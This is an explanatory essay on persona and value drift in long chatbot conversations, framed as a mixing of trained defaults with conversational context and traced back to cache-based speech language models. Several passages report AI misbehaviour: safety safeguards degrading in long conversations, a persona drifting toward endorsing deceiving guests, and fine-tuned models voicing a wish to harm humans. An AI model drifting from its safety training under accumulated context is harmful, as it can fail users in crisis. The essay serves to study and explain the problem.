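# Persona and value drift in long conversations as a mixing of context and learned defaults

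## What persona and value drift are, and what a model mixes when it replies

Persona drift is a change in the character that a language model's replies express, caused by the text accumulated in the conversation while the model itself stays the same. For example, a tutor meant to ask probing questions may start giving answers, or an assistant may pick up the user's sarcasm. Value drift is the same kind of change in stated values, moral judgments, or the choices that express them. One explanation is that each reply mixes tendencies fixed in training with the influence of the conversation so far, in proportions that training also set.

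### Where the default comes from

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of two hundred words takes a few hundred rounds.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers adjust them until the model is good at continuing all kinds of documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that this requires modelling people. In their example story, a man must write a job reference for a friend but secretly wants the job himself. A model can't continue the story plausibly without keeping track of what he wants. A freshly pretrained model can therefore write in almost anyone's voice.

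Post-training narrows the characters a model might play down to one, usually called the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods as fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of good behaviour. The Assistant is the helpful, polite character people meet when they open a chat. A model's *default* is what it tends to say or value before the conversation gives it reason to do otherwise. The model can still play other characters, though. Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, recorded the models' internal activity, and concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant.

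### What the model reads

The *context* is all the text a model can read when it writes its next reply, and the context window is the limit on its length. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's current models. User messages, attached documents and the model's own earlier replies all count towards the limit. The earlier replies matter a good deal for drift, because if the fifth reply is slightly more sarcastic than the fourth, the model reads that sarcasm before it writes the sixth.

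The context usually begins with a system prompt, a text that tells the model how to behave. It may be as short as "Always reply in French", an example from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), or it may set out a name, a biography and a list of forbidden topics. The system prompt is part of the context and does not change the model's learned defaults. Developers still want the model to treat it as authoritative. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, for example, describes a chain of command that includes instructions from the company, developers and users.

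A reply has three sources: the trained default, the assigned instruction, and the rest of the conversation. They normally act together, which makes it hard to see what each contributes, but a software fault once separated the instruction from the other two. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, which began to speak of Paul as somebody else. The software had sent the persona instruction only on the first turn of a session, so resumed turns included the full conversation history but not the instruction. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that repeated automated check-ins had weakened the persona, but the agent never failed in 46 trials with the persona in the system prompt on every turn, including a word-for-word replay of the incident.

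Reproducing the fault on purpose gave failures in 37 of 40 sessions, against none in 20 when the instruction was present. When Fraile Navarro asked such agents who was speaking, most answered that they were Claude. Yet when the turn before the loss had been a persona-rich exchange with a human, and not an automated check-in, the agent treated Paul as a third party in none of 20 sessions. The conversation alone could hold the character up, at least for the next turn. (The view of the default is not perfectly clean, because the coding software's own system prompt was still in place.)

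### Drift as a difference between two distributions

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, supply the definition that fits best. Take a fixed question, the probe. Put it to the model with nothing before it, then put it to the same model after a conversation. Drift is the difference between

p(reply | probe) and p(reply | probe, conversation).

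The vertical bar means "given". Any system prompt belongs in both expressions, so that they differ only in the conversation. Both expressions are probability distributions, and one changed answer is weak evidence of drift, because a model that samples its words may answer the same prompt differently on a second try. Geng and colleagues apply the same definition to actions, such as which software tool a model chooses. What a model says and what it does need not change together. In their debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated position in 24.9 percent of cases and its behaviour in 40.0 percent.

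Studies measure drift in different ways. *SPASM* (2026), a framework for simulating dialogues, converts the first answer and a later answer to the same probe into vectors that represent their meaning, and measures the distance between them. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) instead defines drift as the gap between the predictions of a test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, when both read the same history at each turn. This is a reasonable way to test whether a weaker model keeps to a goal as well as a stronger one. But the gap can be wide on the first turn, before any conversation has taken place, and it would stay at zero if both models changed in the same way. The paper's figures therefore can't be compared directly with those from a before-and-after test.

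Several other things look like drift from the user's chair.

Marks and colleagues discuss models that expressed a desire to harm humans after being fine-tuned on insecure code. The fine-tuning changed the models' weights, so their changed character also appears in a new chat, whereas drift in the sense used here goes away when the accumulated text is removed.

**Missing text.** Paul's missing instruction is one case. Text also goes missing when a chat interface drops the oldest messages because the window is full, or when software replaces a long history with a summary (*compaction*). An instruction that is no longer in the context cannot influence the reply, which is enough to explain why the model stops following it. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Persistent Personas?*. Their longest dialogue ran to about 110,000 tokens in a window of 262,000, and personas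 still faded.

**Loss of skill** is different from persona drift. A model's accuracy and recall fall as the context grows, an effect Anthropic calls context rot, but a model that misremembers a date from an early message has not changed character. The practical way to separate the two is to run a model without a persona through the same conversation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did this and found that, in task-oriented dialogues, answers to general instructions got worse in later rounds with or without a persona. The persona is therefore very unlikely to have caused that part of the decline.

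**A warranted change of mind** counts under the definition because the two distributions really do differ. A model that learns halfway through that the user has a nut allergy should change its recipe. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something different after earlier signs of distress. OpenAI trains its model to respond accordingly. No distance measure can separate these changes from the bad ones, so someone has to judge whether the conversation supplied a reason for the change. That is easy for a recipe, but people will disagree about whether a moral opinion should have changed after ten rounds of argument.

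### Two directions

Researchers use "persona drift" for changes that can run in opposite directions. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses the term to mean a progressive divergence from an assigned role, and it reviews one study in which models return to their default responses. In Lu and colleagues' work, the model drifts away from the default Assistant.

An invented case shows how both can happen. A cookery site uses a system prompt to make its model a gruff ship's cook. A user asks how long to boil an egg, and the model replies, "Six minutes. Then cold water. Next." After forty messages about unit conversions and shopping lists, the user asks about the egg again. This time the model replies, "Great question! Here are some simple steps for a perfectly boiled egg." This change from the cook back to the Assistant is called *return to the default*.

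Now suppose the forty messages were dreamy reflections on the kitchen as a temple. The user asks about the egg, and the reply is, "The egg knows its own hour. Listen to the water." Nothing in the system prompt called for this style, and the Assistant does not normally talk this way. The style came from the user. This is *pull of the context*, and it works on values as well. If the user had spent those messages arguing that a host may hide meat stock from vegetarian guests, and the cook's answer had changed from "Tell them" to "What they don't know won't hurt them", that would be value drift toward the context.

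Studies have measured drift in both directions. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to models playing fictional characters. Over the dialogue, the scores moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no persona. Li and colleagues had two copies of one chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. Within eight rounds, the chatbot under test followed its own prompt less and had begun to follow its partner's, which it could infer only from the way the partner wrote. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, paired different models in 20-turn debates and found that some strongly influence their partners to behave like them. Models that debated Claude Haiku took on its habit of commenting on the discussion itself.

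If the partner talks like a standard Assistant, which is also the model's default, a model that loses its persona will sound the same as one that imitates its partner. Researchers can distinguish the two causes only if the partner sounds different from the default.

### The mixing account in four premises

No single work appears to state the whole account. It has four premises:

1. Replies behave like a weighted mixture of the default and the context.
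2. The context's weight grows with consistent material and falls as that material ages.
3. Training produced this weighting rule because the rule improved prediction.
4. Changing the mixing weights changes drift in predictable ways.

The formal version of *The persona selection model* comes closest to a joint statement. In this version, pretraining gives a distribution over personas, post-training updates that distribution, and the conversation narrows it further. Marks and colleagues credit earlier writers with the general idea. Their version has no rule for how fast old context loses influence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) contributes most of the mathematics.

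In its simplest form the mixture is

p(reply) = (1 − λ) × D(reply) + λ × C(reply),

where D is the probability under the default, C is the probability that the context's own patterns suggest, and λ, the *mixing weight*, is the context's share, between 0 and 1. Say the default gives a mystical answer about eggs a probability of 2 percent and the patterns of the dreamy conversation give it 60 percent. With λ at 0.1 the mixture comes to 7.8 percent. With λ at 0.5 it comes to 31 percent. Some older language models did literally this sum, with a cache of recent words supplying C.

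A modern model contains no such dial, so the first premise is only that replies *behave like* a mixture. Bigelow and colleagues instead combine the parts in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between one hypothesis's probability and its rival's. On that scale, the default is a starting value, and each piece of evidence in the context adds to it. In both forms, a strong default resists change and consistent context gradually overcomes that resistance, but the shape of the change differs.

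The premise about growth and ageing lets one account cover both directions of drift. The system prompt is the oldest text in the context. If its influence fades and little in the conversation renews it, the model drifts back towards its learned default. If the conversation keeps supplying some other character, the model takes on that character instead. Li and colleagues found a possible sign of this fading in LLaMA2-7B's attention to its system prompt, meaning the weights that set how much the model draws on those tokens. In the part of the network they plotted, the prompt's share of attention stayed roughly level within a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They call the link with drift a hypothesis because they observed only that the two occur together.

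Training would produce such a rule because documents mostly keep the same voice throughout. A page that opens in legal prose usually continues in legal prose, and a predictor that ignored this would make avoidable errors. Bigelow and colleagues cite a series of studies that treat learning from context as inference over hypotheses acquired in pretraining, though the recent confirmations come from toy settings. The premise is plausible for large commercial models, but it has been tested much less directly than the other premises.

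The claim of predictability has firmer support, within limits. Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of examples of a given persona in Llama-3.1-8B's context and the strength of *activation steering*, which pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. They treated steering as a change in the starting value. On held-out data, their formula's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. But these were yes-or-no questions after at most 128 tidy examples, which is very different from a wandering conversation. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark built on long coding sessions, fits the account less well. It finds that compaction does not reliably reset persona drift, although replacing old text with a summary should weaken that text's influence unless the summary preserves the persona. Drift also differed widely among the 23 models tested,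 even between models from the same company, so no single value of λ can fit them all.

### Why it matters

Much of what makes a chatbot safe is part of its default. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025, after what it called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. It wrote that its safeguards work better in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, a model may point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against the safeguards. Lu and colleagues produced a similar failure in a test conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in distress.

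On the mixing account, "degrade" means that the training has less influence on the reply, though the training itself is intact. A deployed model's weights don't change during a chat, and the same model would presumably offer the hotline again in a new one.

OpenAI has since reported over 95 percent reliability for an updated GPT-5 in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026 the company announced a 50 percent improvement in safe responses on its own long-conversation tests for suicide and self-harm. It achieved this second gain by training the model to take more account of earlier messages, so that it would notice risk building up. Simply reducing the influence of context would have made the model's responses in those cases worse.

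## Older adaptive language models: caches, decay and change of domain

Speech researchers were mixing a fixed default with recent context by the late 1980s. A speech recogniser often has to choose between words that sound alike, and it uses a language model to rate which is more likely at that point. For example, after "He ate the", it might have to choose between "peach" and "teach" (Ueberla, 1994, *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition*).

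The standard language model of the time was the trigram model, which estimates the probability of a word from the two words before it, using counts from a large training text. Its estimates stay fixed after training, even though people repeat themselves. Kuhn (1988), in *A Cache-Based Natural Language Model for Speech Recognition*, supposes that "man" followed "the old" 10 percent of the time in the training text and "band" 1 percent. If the speaker's last few sentences mentioned a band and no man, a human listener would expect "band", but a trigram model would still make "man" ten times as likely.

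Kuhn's remedy was a store of recent words, named after a computer's cache memory, which keeps recently used data quickly accessible because programs tend to reuse it. Kuhn and de Mori (1990) presented the model in a journal article, *A cache-based natural language model for speech recognition*.

### The cache formula

Take any word w. The static model gives it a probability, P_static(w), from the training text. The cache gives it another, P_cache(w), which is the number of times w occurs among the last so many words divided by the size of the cache. The final prediction is the same weighted average as before, now for a single word:

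P(w) = (1 − λ) × P_static(w) + λ × P_cache(w).

Suppose λ, again the context's share, is 0.1, and a word has a static probability of 0.001 and makes up 2 percent of the cache. The static part contributes 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 and the cache contributes 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, so the word's probability is 0.0029, nearly three times its static probability. A word with the same static probability that is missing from the cache drops to 0.0009. The cache therefore gives recent words a large boost and lowers the probability of every other word by at most 10 percent.

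With λ at 0.1, though, the cache would not make "band" more likely than "man". If "band" makes up a tenth of the cache, its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.019, still far below the 0.09 for "man". At λ = 0.5, "band" reaches 0.055 and "man" falls to 0.05. Whether the context overrides the default depends on both λ and how strongly the context favors one word.

Rearranging the formula gives the distance the prediction moves away from the default:

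P − P_static = λ × (P_cache − P_static).

If the context and the default agree, the model's predictions stay the same for any value of λ. A large drift in a model's replies could therefore come from a high λ or from a conversation very unlike the default, and we can't tell which from the size of the change alone.

Kuhn's own version kept separate caches of 200 words for 19 parts of speech, each with its own λ, because Kuhn expected nouns to come in bursts and prepositions to stay steady. But *Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words* reports early trials, with three hand-picked weights, in which the cache helped prepositions more than singular nouns. For singular nouns the best weight was 0.2, which multiplied the probability of the correct word by 2.3 on average, and a weight of 0.9 did worse than no cache. For prepositions the best weight was 0.5, which multiplied the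 probability by 7.5. Kuhn guessed that there are so few prepositions that 200 of them give reliable counts, whereas 200 nouns do not. So the best weight on the context depended on how good an estimate the context could supply for each kind of word.

### Choosing the weight

Engineers usually choose the λ that makes held-out text, which the static model has never seen, most probable. If they used the training text instead, λ would come out too low, because the static model has already counted those words and would predict them better than it predicts new text.

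The fitting procedure starts with any λ. For each word of the held-out text, it computes the fraction of the word's probability that came from the cache. For the word in the example above, this is 0.002 out of 0.0029, or 69 percent, and for a word missing from the cache it is zero. The average of these fractions over the whole text becomes the new λ, and the procedure repeats until λ stops changing.

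Jelinek, Merialdo and colleagues, in *A Dynamic Language Model for Speech Recognition*, a paper of 1991 from IBM, got values between 0.07 and 0.28. The value varied with the size of the cache and with the static model. Their cache counted pairs and triples of words as well as single ones, and it lowered perplexity by 8 to 23 percent. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A model that always spreads its bets equally over 100 words has a perplexity of 100, and lower is better.)

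Kuhn's thesis reports a far bigger improvement in perplexity, from 332 to 107. None of the later caches described below comes near a cut of two-thirds. The result needs some caution because the static model had learned from only about 390,000 words, and the test text kept samples of the same genre together, which Kuhn acknowledged would help the cache. The journal article also has a published erratum, *Corrections to "A Cache-Based Language Model for Speech Recognition"* (Kuhn and de Mori, 1992).

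The fitted weights are indirect evidence for the third premise of the mixing account, that training produces the weighting rule because the rule improves prediction. If recent words had added no useful information, fitting would have pushed λ to zero. Instead, it settled well above zero and well below one half. Pretraining also adjusts a model to make text more probable, so the same pressure applies to modern models. The evidence is indirect because nobody fits a λ in a modern model, but it shows that a predictor does better on ordinary text when it uses both recent words and learned defaults.

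The cache's weight, λ, could grow as the conversation gets longer, since a nearly empty cache is a poor guide. Kuhn considered this but, for simplicity, switched each cache on at full weight once it held five words. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, tried the gradual version, on the assumption that a cache becomes more useful as it holds more data. Each component's weight rose linearly from a starting value as the document went on, then stopped rising after a set number of words. An automatic search chose the starting value, the slope and the number of words. It nearly always set that number at or near one million, the highest value allowed, and made the slope small. News articles are far shorter than that, so the growing weight was, in Goodman's words, "essentially ignored".

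This casts some doubt on the premise that the context's weight grows as consistent material accumulates, but a context's effect can grow even if its weight stays fixed. When Jelinek and colleagues put their cache into a working recogniser, they held its weight, λ, at 0.2 throughout. The cache cut recognition errors by 5 or 6 percent in the first 300 words of a document and by 24 percent after the first 500, because it held more words by then and so gave better predictions. Similarly, a conversation might influence a chatbot more at turn 40 than at turn 4 simply because there is a clearer pattern to follow.

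### Decay

In a plain cache, a word from 400 words ago counts as much as the last word spoken, until it drops out altogether. Clarkson and Robinson, in *Language Model Adaptation Using Mixtures and an Exponentially Decaying Cache*, found this implausible and in 1997 replaced the count with a sum of fading weights. An occurrence at a distance of d words contributes

exp(−α × d),

where α is the decay rate, and a constant then scales the results so that the cache's probabilities add up to one. The half-life is the distance at which an occurrence has lost half its weight. Setting exp(−α × d) to one half gives d = ln 2 / α. At α = 0.005, that is about 139 words. A word 500 words back keeps 8 percent of its original weight, and one 1,000 words back keeps less than 1 percent.

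Clarkson and Robinson tested a range of decay rates on the British National Corpus, 100 million words of mixed British English. The best rate, 0.005, reduced perplexity from 165.5 to 141.8. The best cache without decay, which held 500 words, reached 144.7, so most of the improvement came from the cache itself, and decay reduced perplexity by about another 2 percent. Verwimp, Pelemans and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Weighted Neural Cache Language Models for ASR*, fitted a decaying cache on Wikipedia articles with a much more modern static model and also arrived at 0.005, with values from 0.004 to 0.008 for other variants.

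Some evidence suggests that the fading is a property of text and not just a convenient formula. Niesler and Woodland (1997), in *Modelling Word-Pair Relations in a Category-Based Language Model*, observed that when two words are related, the probability of the second falls exponentially with its distance from the first, towards a constant base rate.

For a sense of scale, imagine an instruction of 200 words at the top of a conversation, followed by 1,000 words of chat. In a plain cache large enough to hold everything, the instruction makes up 17 percent of the total. In a cache with a half-life of 139 words it has 0.4 percent. (A modern model's attention does not follow this curve, and a system prompt with that little influence would be useless.)

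The lost share goes to the newer words rather than the static model, because the cache's probabilities still add up to one and λ has not changed. So a decaying cache does not by itself return to the default. The ship's cook from the earlier example could turn back into the Assistant in two ways. The forty messages about unit conversions might read like ordinary Assistant talk, so that following the recent context gives the same result as following the default, or λ might fall.

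### Matching the situation, and changing the weights

Neural networks replaced trigram models, and at first they had trouble with long texts too. A recurrent network, the leading type before today's transformers, compresses everything it has read into a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates with every word. Early details get overwritten. In 2017 Grave, Joulin and Usunier added a cache to such a network, usually called the neural cache. It stores each past hidden state together with the word that came next. To make a prediction, it compares the present hidden state with all the stored ones and gives more weight to words that followed similar states:

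P_cache(w) ∝ Σ exp(θ × h_now · h_past),

where the sum runs over the past positions at which the next word was w, the dot product measures how alike the two states are, and θ sets how strongly likeness counts. Verwimp and colleagues illustrate this with an article on the Chinese poet Du Fu. A plain cache raises "Fu" everywhere in the article, while the neural cache raises it mostly after "Du".

On the same Wikipedia text and with the same base network, the plain decaying cache lowered perplexity from 98 to 84, and the neural cache lowered it to 70. The fitted λ, the cache's share of the mixture, was also higher for the neural cache (0.15 versus 0.10), because a context component that predicts better gets a larger share.

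Verwimp and colleagues also tried giving the cache more weight for topical words, which occur in few documents, than for words like "the". With the neural cache, this alone brought no improvement. When they also kept the most common words out of the cache, perplexity fell to 66, and the cache's weight for the most topical words came close to 0.45. This is not directly comparable with Kuhn's apparently opposite result for prepositions, because Kuhn's preposition cache only had to choose among prepositions, after another part of the model had estimated how likely a preposition was.

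Dynamic evaluation takes a different route to the same end. Instead of adding a store of words, it goes on training the network while the network reads. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, split the text into segments of five words. The network predicts a segment, and a small training step then adjusts its weights so that it would have predicted that segment better. In the simpler version of their rule, the step is

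new weights = old weights − η × gradient + δ × (trained weights − old weights).

The gradient term moves the weights towards the recent text, at a speed set by η. The last term pulls them back towards their trained values at a rate δ, so each adjustment is multiplied by 1 − δ with every new segment. If δ were 0.01, an adjustment would halve in 69 segments, or about 345 words.

In dynamic evaluation, the model returns to its default as its adaptation fades, whereas fading works differently in a cache. On newspaper text, adding this pull toward the default lowered perplexity modestly, from 75.6 to 74.8, which suggests that a model predicts better when it discards what it learned from older text. Of these older methods, dynamic evaluation most closely resembles a return to the default, but it is not drift in the sense used for chatbots because it changes the network's weights.

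| Method | Test text | Perplexity without it | Perplexity with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache of 1,000 words (Jelinek and colleagues) | Dictated insurance documents | 262 | 202 | 23% |
| Decaying cache (Clarkson and Robinson) | British National Corpus | 166 | 142 | 14% |
| Decaying cache (Verwimp and colleagues) | Wikipedia articles | 98 | 84 | 15% |
| Neural cache (Verwimp and colleagues) | Wikipedia articles | 98 | 70 | 29% |
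| Dynamic evaluation (Krause and colleagues) | Wikipedia articles | 103 | 60 | 42% |

The perplexities in different rows come from different base models, so the last two rows can't be compared fairly. Krause and colleagues compared the two methods on near-identical copies of a stronger network. The neural cache lowered perplexity from 66 to 52, and dynamic evaluation lowered it from 66 to 44.

### Text from another domain

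All these methods help most when the static model predicts the text poorly. Two of the three test sets that Jelinek and colleagues used came from the same collection of insurance documents as the training text, and the cache lowered perplexity on them by 8 and 18 percent. The third consisted of documents dictated in a field trial at the same company. The static model predicted these much less well, and the cache lowered perplexity by 23 percent, though the set contained only about 4,000 words.

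Krause and colleagues ran a much harsher test. They tested a character-level network, trained on a Wikipedia file with very little Spanish in it, on Spanish speeches from the European Parliament and, for comparison, on unseen text from the Wikipedia file. Dynamic evaluation gave a clear advantage within a few hundred characters on both. The advantage stopped growing after 2,000 to 3,000 characters on the Wikipedia text, but on the Spanish it was much larger and kept growing as the network processed more text.

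They then had both versions of the network continue the Spanish text. The fixed version had just read 10,000 characters of Spanish, but within a few words it switched to English in the style of its Wikipedia file. The adapting version wrote something like Spanish for the full 300 characters, with some real words and many invented ones. The fixed version's switch resembles a return to the default, in a network that had plenty of contrary evidence but little ability to use it. A modern model could easily continue in Spanish, but the comparison still suggests that a default can return because a model uses its context poorly, and not only because the context has aged.

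Also in 2017, Grave, Cisse and Joulin extended the neural cache to an "unbounded cache". It stores every hidden state the network has produced, up to millions of them, and uses a fast approximate search to find those similar to the current one. In tests on text from distributions absent from the network's training data, it lowered perplexity significantly and could use far longer histories than a local cache of a few thousand words.

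The rearranged formula predicts this pattern. Where the static model is already right, the cache's predictions are similar, so mixing them in changes little. On unfamiliar text the two differ widely, and even a modest λ changes the prediction a lot. If chatbots behave similarly, an ordinary request for help with a spreadsheet should move them very little from their defaults, however long it goes on, and a strange conversation should move them further in the same number of turns.

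### Counting words or identifying the kind of text

A cache raises the probability only of words that have already appeared. If "flour" and "oven" have come up in a document, it makes those two words more probable, but not "yeast". Kuhn suspected in 1988 that people move between "islands" of vocabulary in the course of a day, and that a few words typical of one island should make all its other words more probable.

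Clarkson and Robinson built a topic mixture by sorting their training texts into clusters by similarity and training a separate trigram model on each cluster. The prediction is a weighted sum of all the models, with more weight on those that have better predicted the text so far. With 50 clusters and a general model, the mixture reduced perplexity by 24 percent, compared with 14 percent for the decaying cache.

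Goodman applied the idea to single sentences. In a financial newspaper, a sentence might be market news full of numbers, a report of a promotion or merger, or general news. The sentence's type isn't labeled, so the model starts with a fixed probability for each type and multiplies it by the probability of each new word under that type.

The mixture can settle on one type of text very quickly. Suppose a text is equally likely to be a recipe or a contract, and each word is on average one and a half times as probable under the right type as under the wrong one. After 20 words, about a sentence, the odds are 1.5 multiplied by itself 20 times, or more than 3,000 to 1. (Words in a sentence depend on one another, so real odds build more slowly. In logarithms the factors add, which is the form Bigelow and colleagues use for personas.) If the text is a recipe, the mixture has by then in effect switched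 to the recipe model, which makes "yeast" more probable even if it hasn't appeared, whereas a cache can raise the probability of only the 20 words it has seen.

The decaying cache and the topic mixture capture some of the same information. The cache alone lowered perplexity by 14 percent, while adding it to a mixture of 30 topics lowered perplexity by a further 9 percent, to 30 percent below the plain trigram model. The cache still helps when the topic is known because it also captures names and pet phrases that are specific to one document.

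Goodman's experiments with different amounts of training text suggest that sentence mixtures are a better guide to modern models than caches are. Caching gave the largest improvement of any technique when training text was scarce or moderate, whereas sentence mixtures helped more as training text increased, improving prediction by about 0.1 bits per word after 100,000 words and by nearly 0.3 bits after 284 million. This makes sense, because a mixture can only choose among kinds of text it has learned well, and more training gives it more to choose from. Today's models are trained on vastly more text, so it's a fair guess that a conversation affects them largely by identifying something they have already learned, such as a genre, a relationship or a type of character.

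In a topic mixture, the conversation supplies hardly any content. It selects among patterns the model learned in training, much as a conversation narrows the range of personas in the account by Marks and colleagues. This makes default and context harder to treat as separate ingredients. Drift also need not be gradual. A model that counts recent words should slide slowly towards its partner's habits, while one that identifies the topic could change its behaviour within a few sentences and then hold steady. That possibility is relevant to coding sessions, where drift can set in early.

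### Errors that enter the cache

In practice, a speech recogniser fills its cache with words from its own transcripts, so one error can lead to another. In Goodman's example, a user says "recognize speech" and the system transcribes it as "wreck a nice beach". "Beach" is now in the cache, so when the user later says "speech recognition", the system may produce "beach wreck ignition".

A single recognition error in the cache can be enough to cause another. Suppose the speaker says "speech", but the recording fits "speech" and "beach" equally well. The static model gives "speech" a probability of 0.001 and "beach" half that, so without the cache the system would correctly choose "speech". But if the cache holds 200 words, including one mistaken "beach" and no "speech", and λ is 0.1, then "beach" gets 0.00045 from the static model and 0.0005 from the cache, a total of 0.00095. "Speech" gets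 0.0009, all from the static model. The system therefore writes "beach" again, which adds a second "beach" to the cache and makes the same error more likely the next time the speaker says "speech".

Jelinek and colleagues kept recognition errors out of their cache by filling it with corrected text, which requires the speaker to fix every mistake. Goodman used the recogniser's raw output and got no reduction in errors from caching. When the mixing weights came from error-free text, caching did worse than no cache, because those weights were too high for a cache full of the recogniser's own mistakes. According to Goodman, commercial products often shipped with the cache turned off because users would not reliably make corrections, and uncorrected mistakes are "locked in".

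Clarkson and Robinson tested how well each method tolerates errors by replacing a share of the earlier words with random ones. The decaying cache beat the plain trigram model with up to 30 percent of the words wrong, and topic mixtures did so with up to 50 percent. Random errors don't favor any topic, so they do less harm to an estimate of the whole text's topic than to counts of individual words. Real speech recognition errors do more harm than random ones because the same mistakes tend to recur.

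The loop does not always do serious damage. Goodman cites a system by Rosenfeld that combined a cache with other techniques. It made about 10 percent fewer errors when it adapted to its own output, and 13 percent fewer when users corrected it at once. Still, good prediction on clean text was a poor guide to performance in use. Clarkson and Robinson (1998), in *The Applicability of Language Model Adaptation for the Broadcast News Task*, observe that adaptive models consistently lower perplexity but have seldom reduced recognition errors correspondingly.

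A chatbot is in a similar position whenever it conditions on its own earlier replies. It learned how much weight to give context by pretraining on mostly human-written documents, where an odd remark early on is usually real evidence about what comes later. In a chat, the odd remark may be an accident of the model's own sampling. The speech experiments can't show whether post-training, which does expose models to their own output, corrects for this.

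### Where the comparison with dialogue stops

A cache can only raise the probability of words that have already occurred. The neural cache is more selective about when to do this, but it is limited to the same words. A cache could therefore plausibly sustain the superficial parts of a persona, such as a greeting or a favourite expression, but most of a persona does not depend on word frequency. For example, a model that has picked up a user's sarcasm can be sarcastic about a new subject in words that neither of them has used before. A cache could not produce this.

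A cache also takes no account of what words mean or who wrote them. If it contains the instruction "Never call the customer 'mate'", "mate" becomes more likely. Post-training teaches a chatbot to treat a system prompt as an order and a user's text as something to respond to, so the same words can have opposite effects on its replies depending on which of the two they appear in. A single λ for the whole context cannot represent this difference. The model would need at least separate weights for the instruction, the user's messages and its own replies.

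Finally, the cache and the static model are separate components, so an engineer can set λ to zero and see what the static model alone would have predicted for the same word. A chatbot uses the same weights to produce its default behavior and to interpret the conversation. The nearest equivalent to setting λ to zero is to delete the conversation and ask again, but that removes everything the user explained as well as any tone the model had picked up.

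## Conversation as evidence against a learned default

Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, use recent words without an engineer having to add a cache. Pretraining only rewards them for predicting the next token, yet they learn to repeat a name from their context, pick up a task from a few examples, or answer in the voice of a persona they have just read. Researchers call this in-context learning because the predictions adapt while the weights stay fixed. If the mixing account is right, persona drift is in-context learning from the conversation.

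### Why training produces context-following

Text is bursty, meaning that a rare word that has appeared once in a document is likely to appear again soon. This property makes a cache useful, and it could also teach a transformer to use its context. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* by varying how bursty the training data was. They used handwritten characters from many alphabets instead of words. The network saw eight pictures of characters, each followed by its label, and then had to label a ninth. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorise the labels in its weights or find the same character among the eight and copy its label. In bursty sequences the ninth character had already appeared three times, but in the others it had usually not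 appeared at all, so copying seldom helped.

Two tests then showed which method a network had learned. The copying test used characters absent from training and labeled them at random, so the answer was only in the context. The memory test used characters from training that had no match in the context. As the share of bursty sequences in training rose, accuracy rose on the copying test and fell on the memory test. Raising the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect.

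These networks could do one or the other well, whereas a chatbot does both. Chan and colleagues got both abilities into one network by making some characters far more common than others, in a Zipf distribution. With an exponent of 1, the second most common item appears half as often as the first, and the third appears a third as often. Word frequencies in natural languages come close to this. The network memorised the most common characters but not the rare ones, and it could still copy labels from the context for characters it had not learned. Training therefore set the balance between memory and context differently for different items, which a single λ cannot represent. By analogy, a chatbot should have a strong default for whatever its training repeated most, such as the Assistant's manner, and rely on the context for whatever its training rarely covered. This is a large extrapolation,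 though, because the network was trained on pictures of letters.

The architecture matters too. Recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same data, never did better than chance at copying.

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, looked inside small transformers to see how the copying works. They generated sequences of 256 characters. Most characters followed each other as they do in Shakespeare, and these "global" pairs were the same in every sequence. But a few trigger characters were each followed by a partner that stayed the same within a sequence and changed between sequences. To predict the partner, a model has to look back at what followed the trigger last time. A transformer with two attention layers did this correctly more than 99 percent of the time when the triggers stayed the same across sequences, while one with a single layer was right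 about 55 percent of the time.

The job needs two layers because it has two steps. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the first layer, one head gives each token a record of the token before it. In the second layer, an *induction head* finds a token whose record matches the current token and copies it forward as the prediction. In the article on Du Fu, when the model reaches "Du" for the second time, the induction head finds the earlier "Fu", whose record shows that it followed "Du", and the model predicts "Fu". Engineers had to build the neural cache, which did a similar job, but induction heads form by themselves in training. Researchers find them throughout transformer language models.

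The small transformers learned the global pairs first and the induction head more slowly. The feed-forward layer, a separate part of the network, held the global pairs. In the analysis by Bietti and colleagues, this layer stores the logarithms of the pairs' probabilities. The network adds the induction head's output to these logarithms, then converts the sum into probabilities. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so even this tiny network does not compute the weighted average that a cache does, and its arithmetic is closer to the log-odds form.

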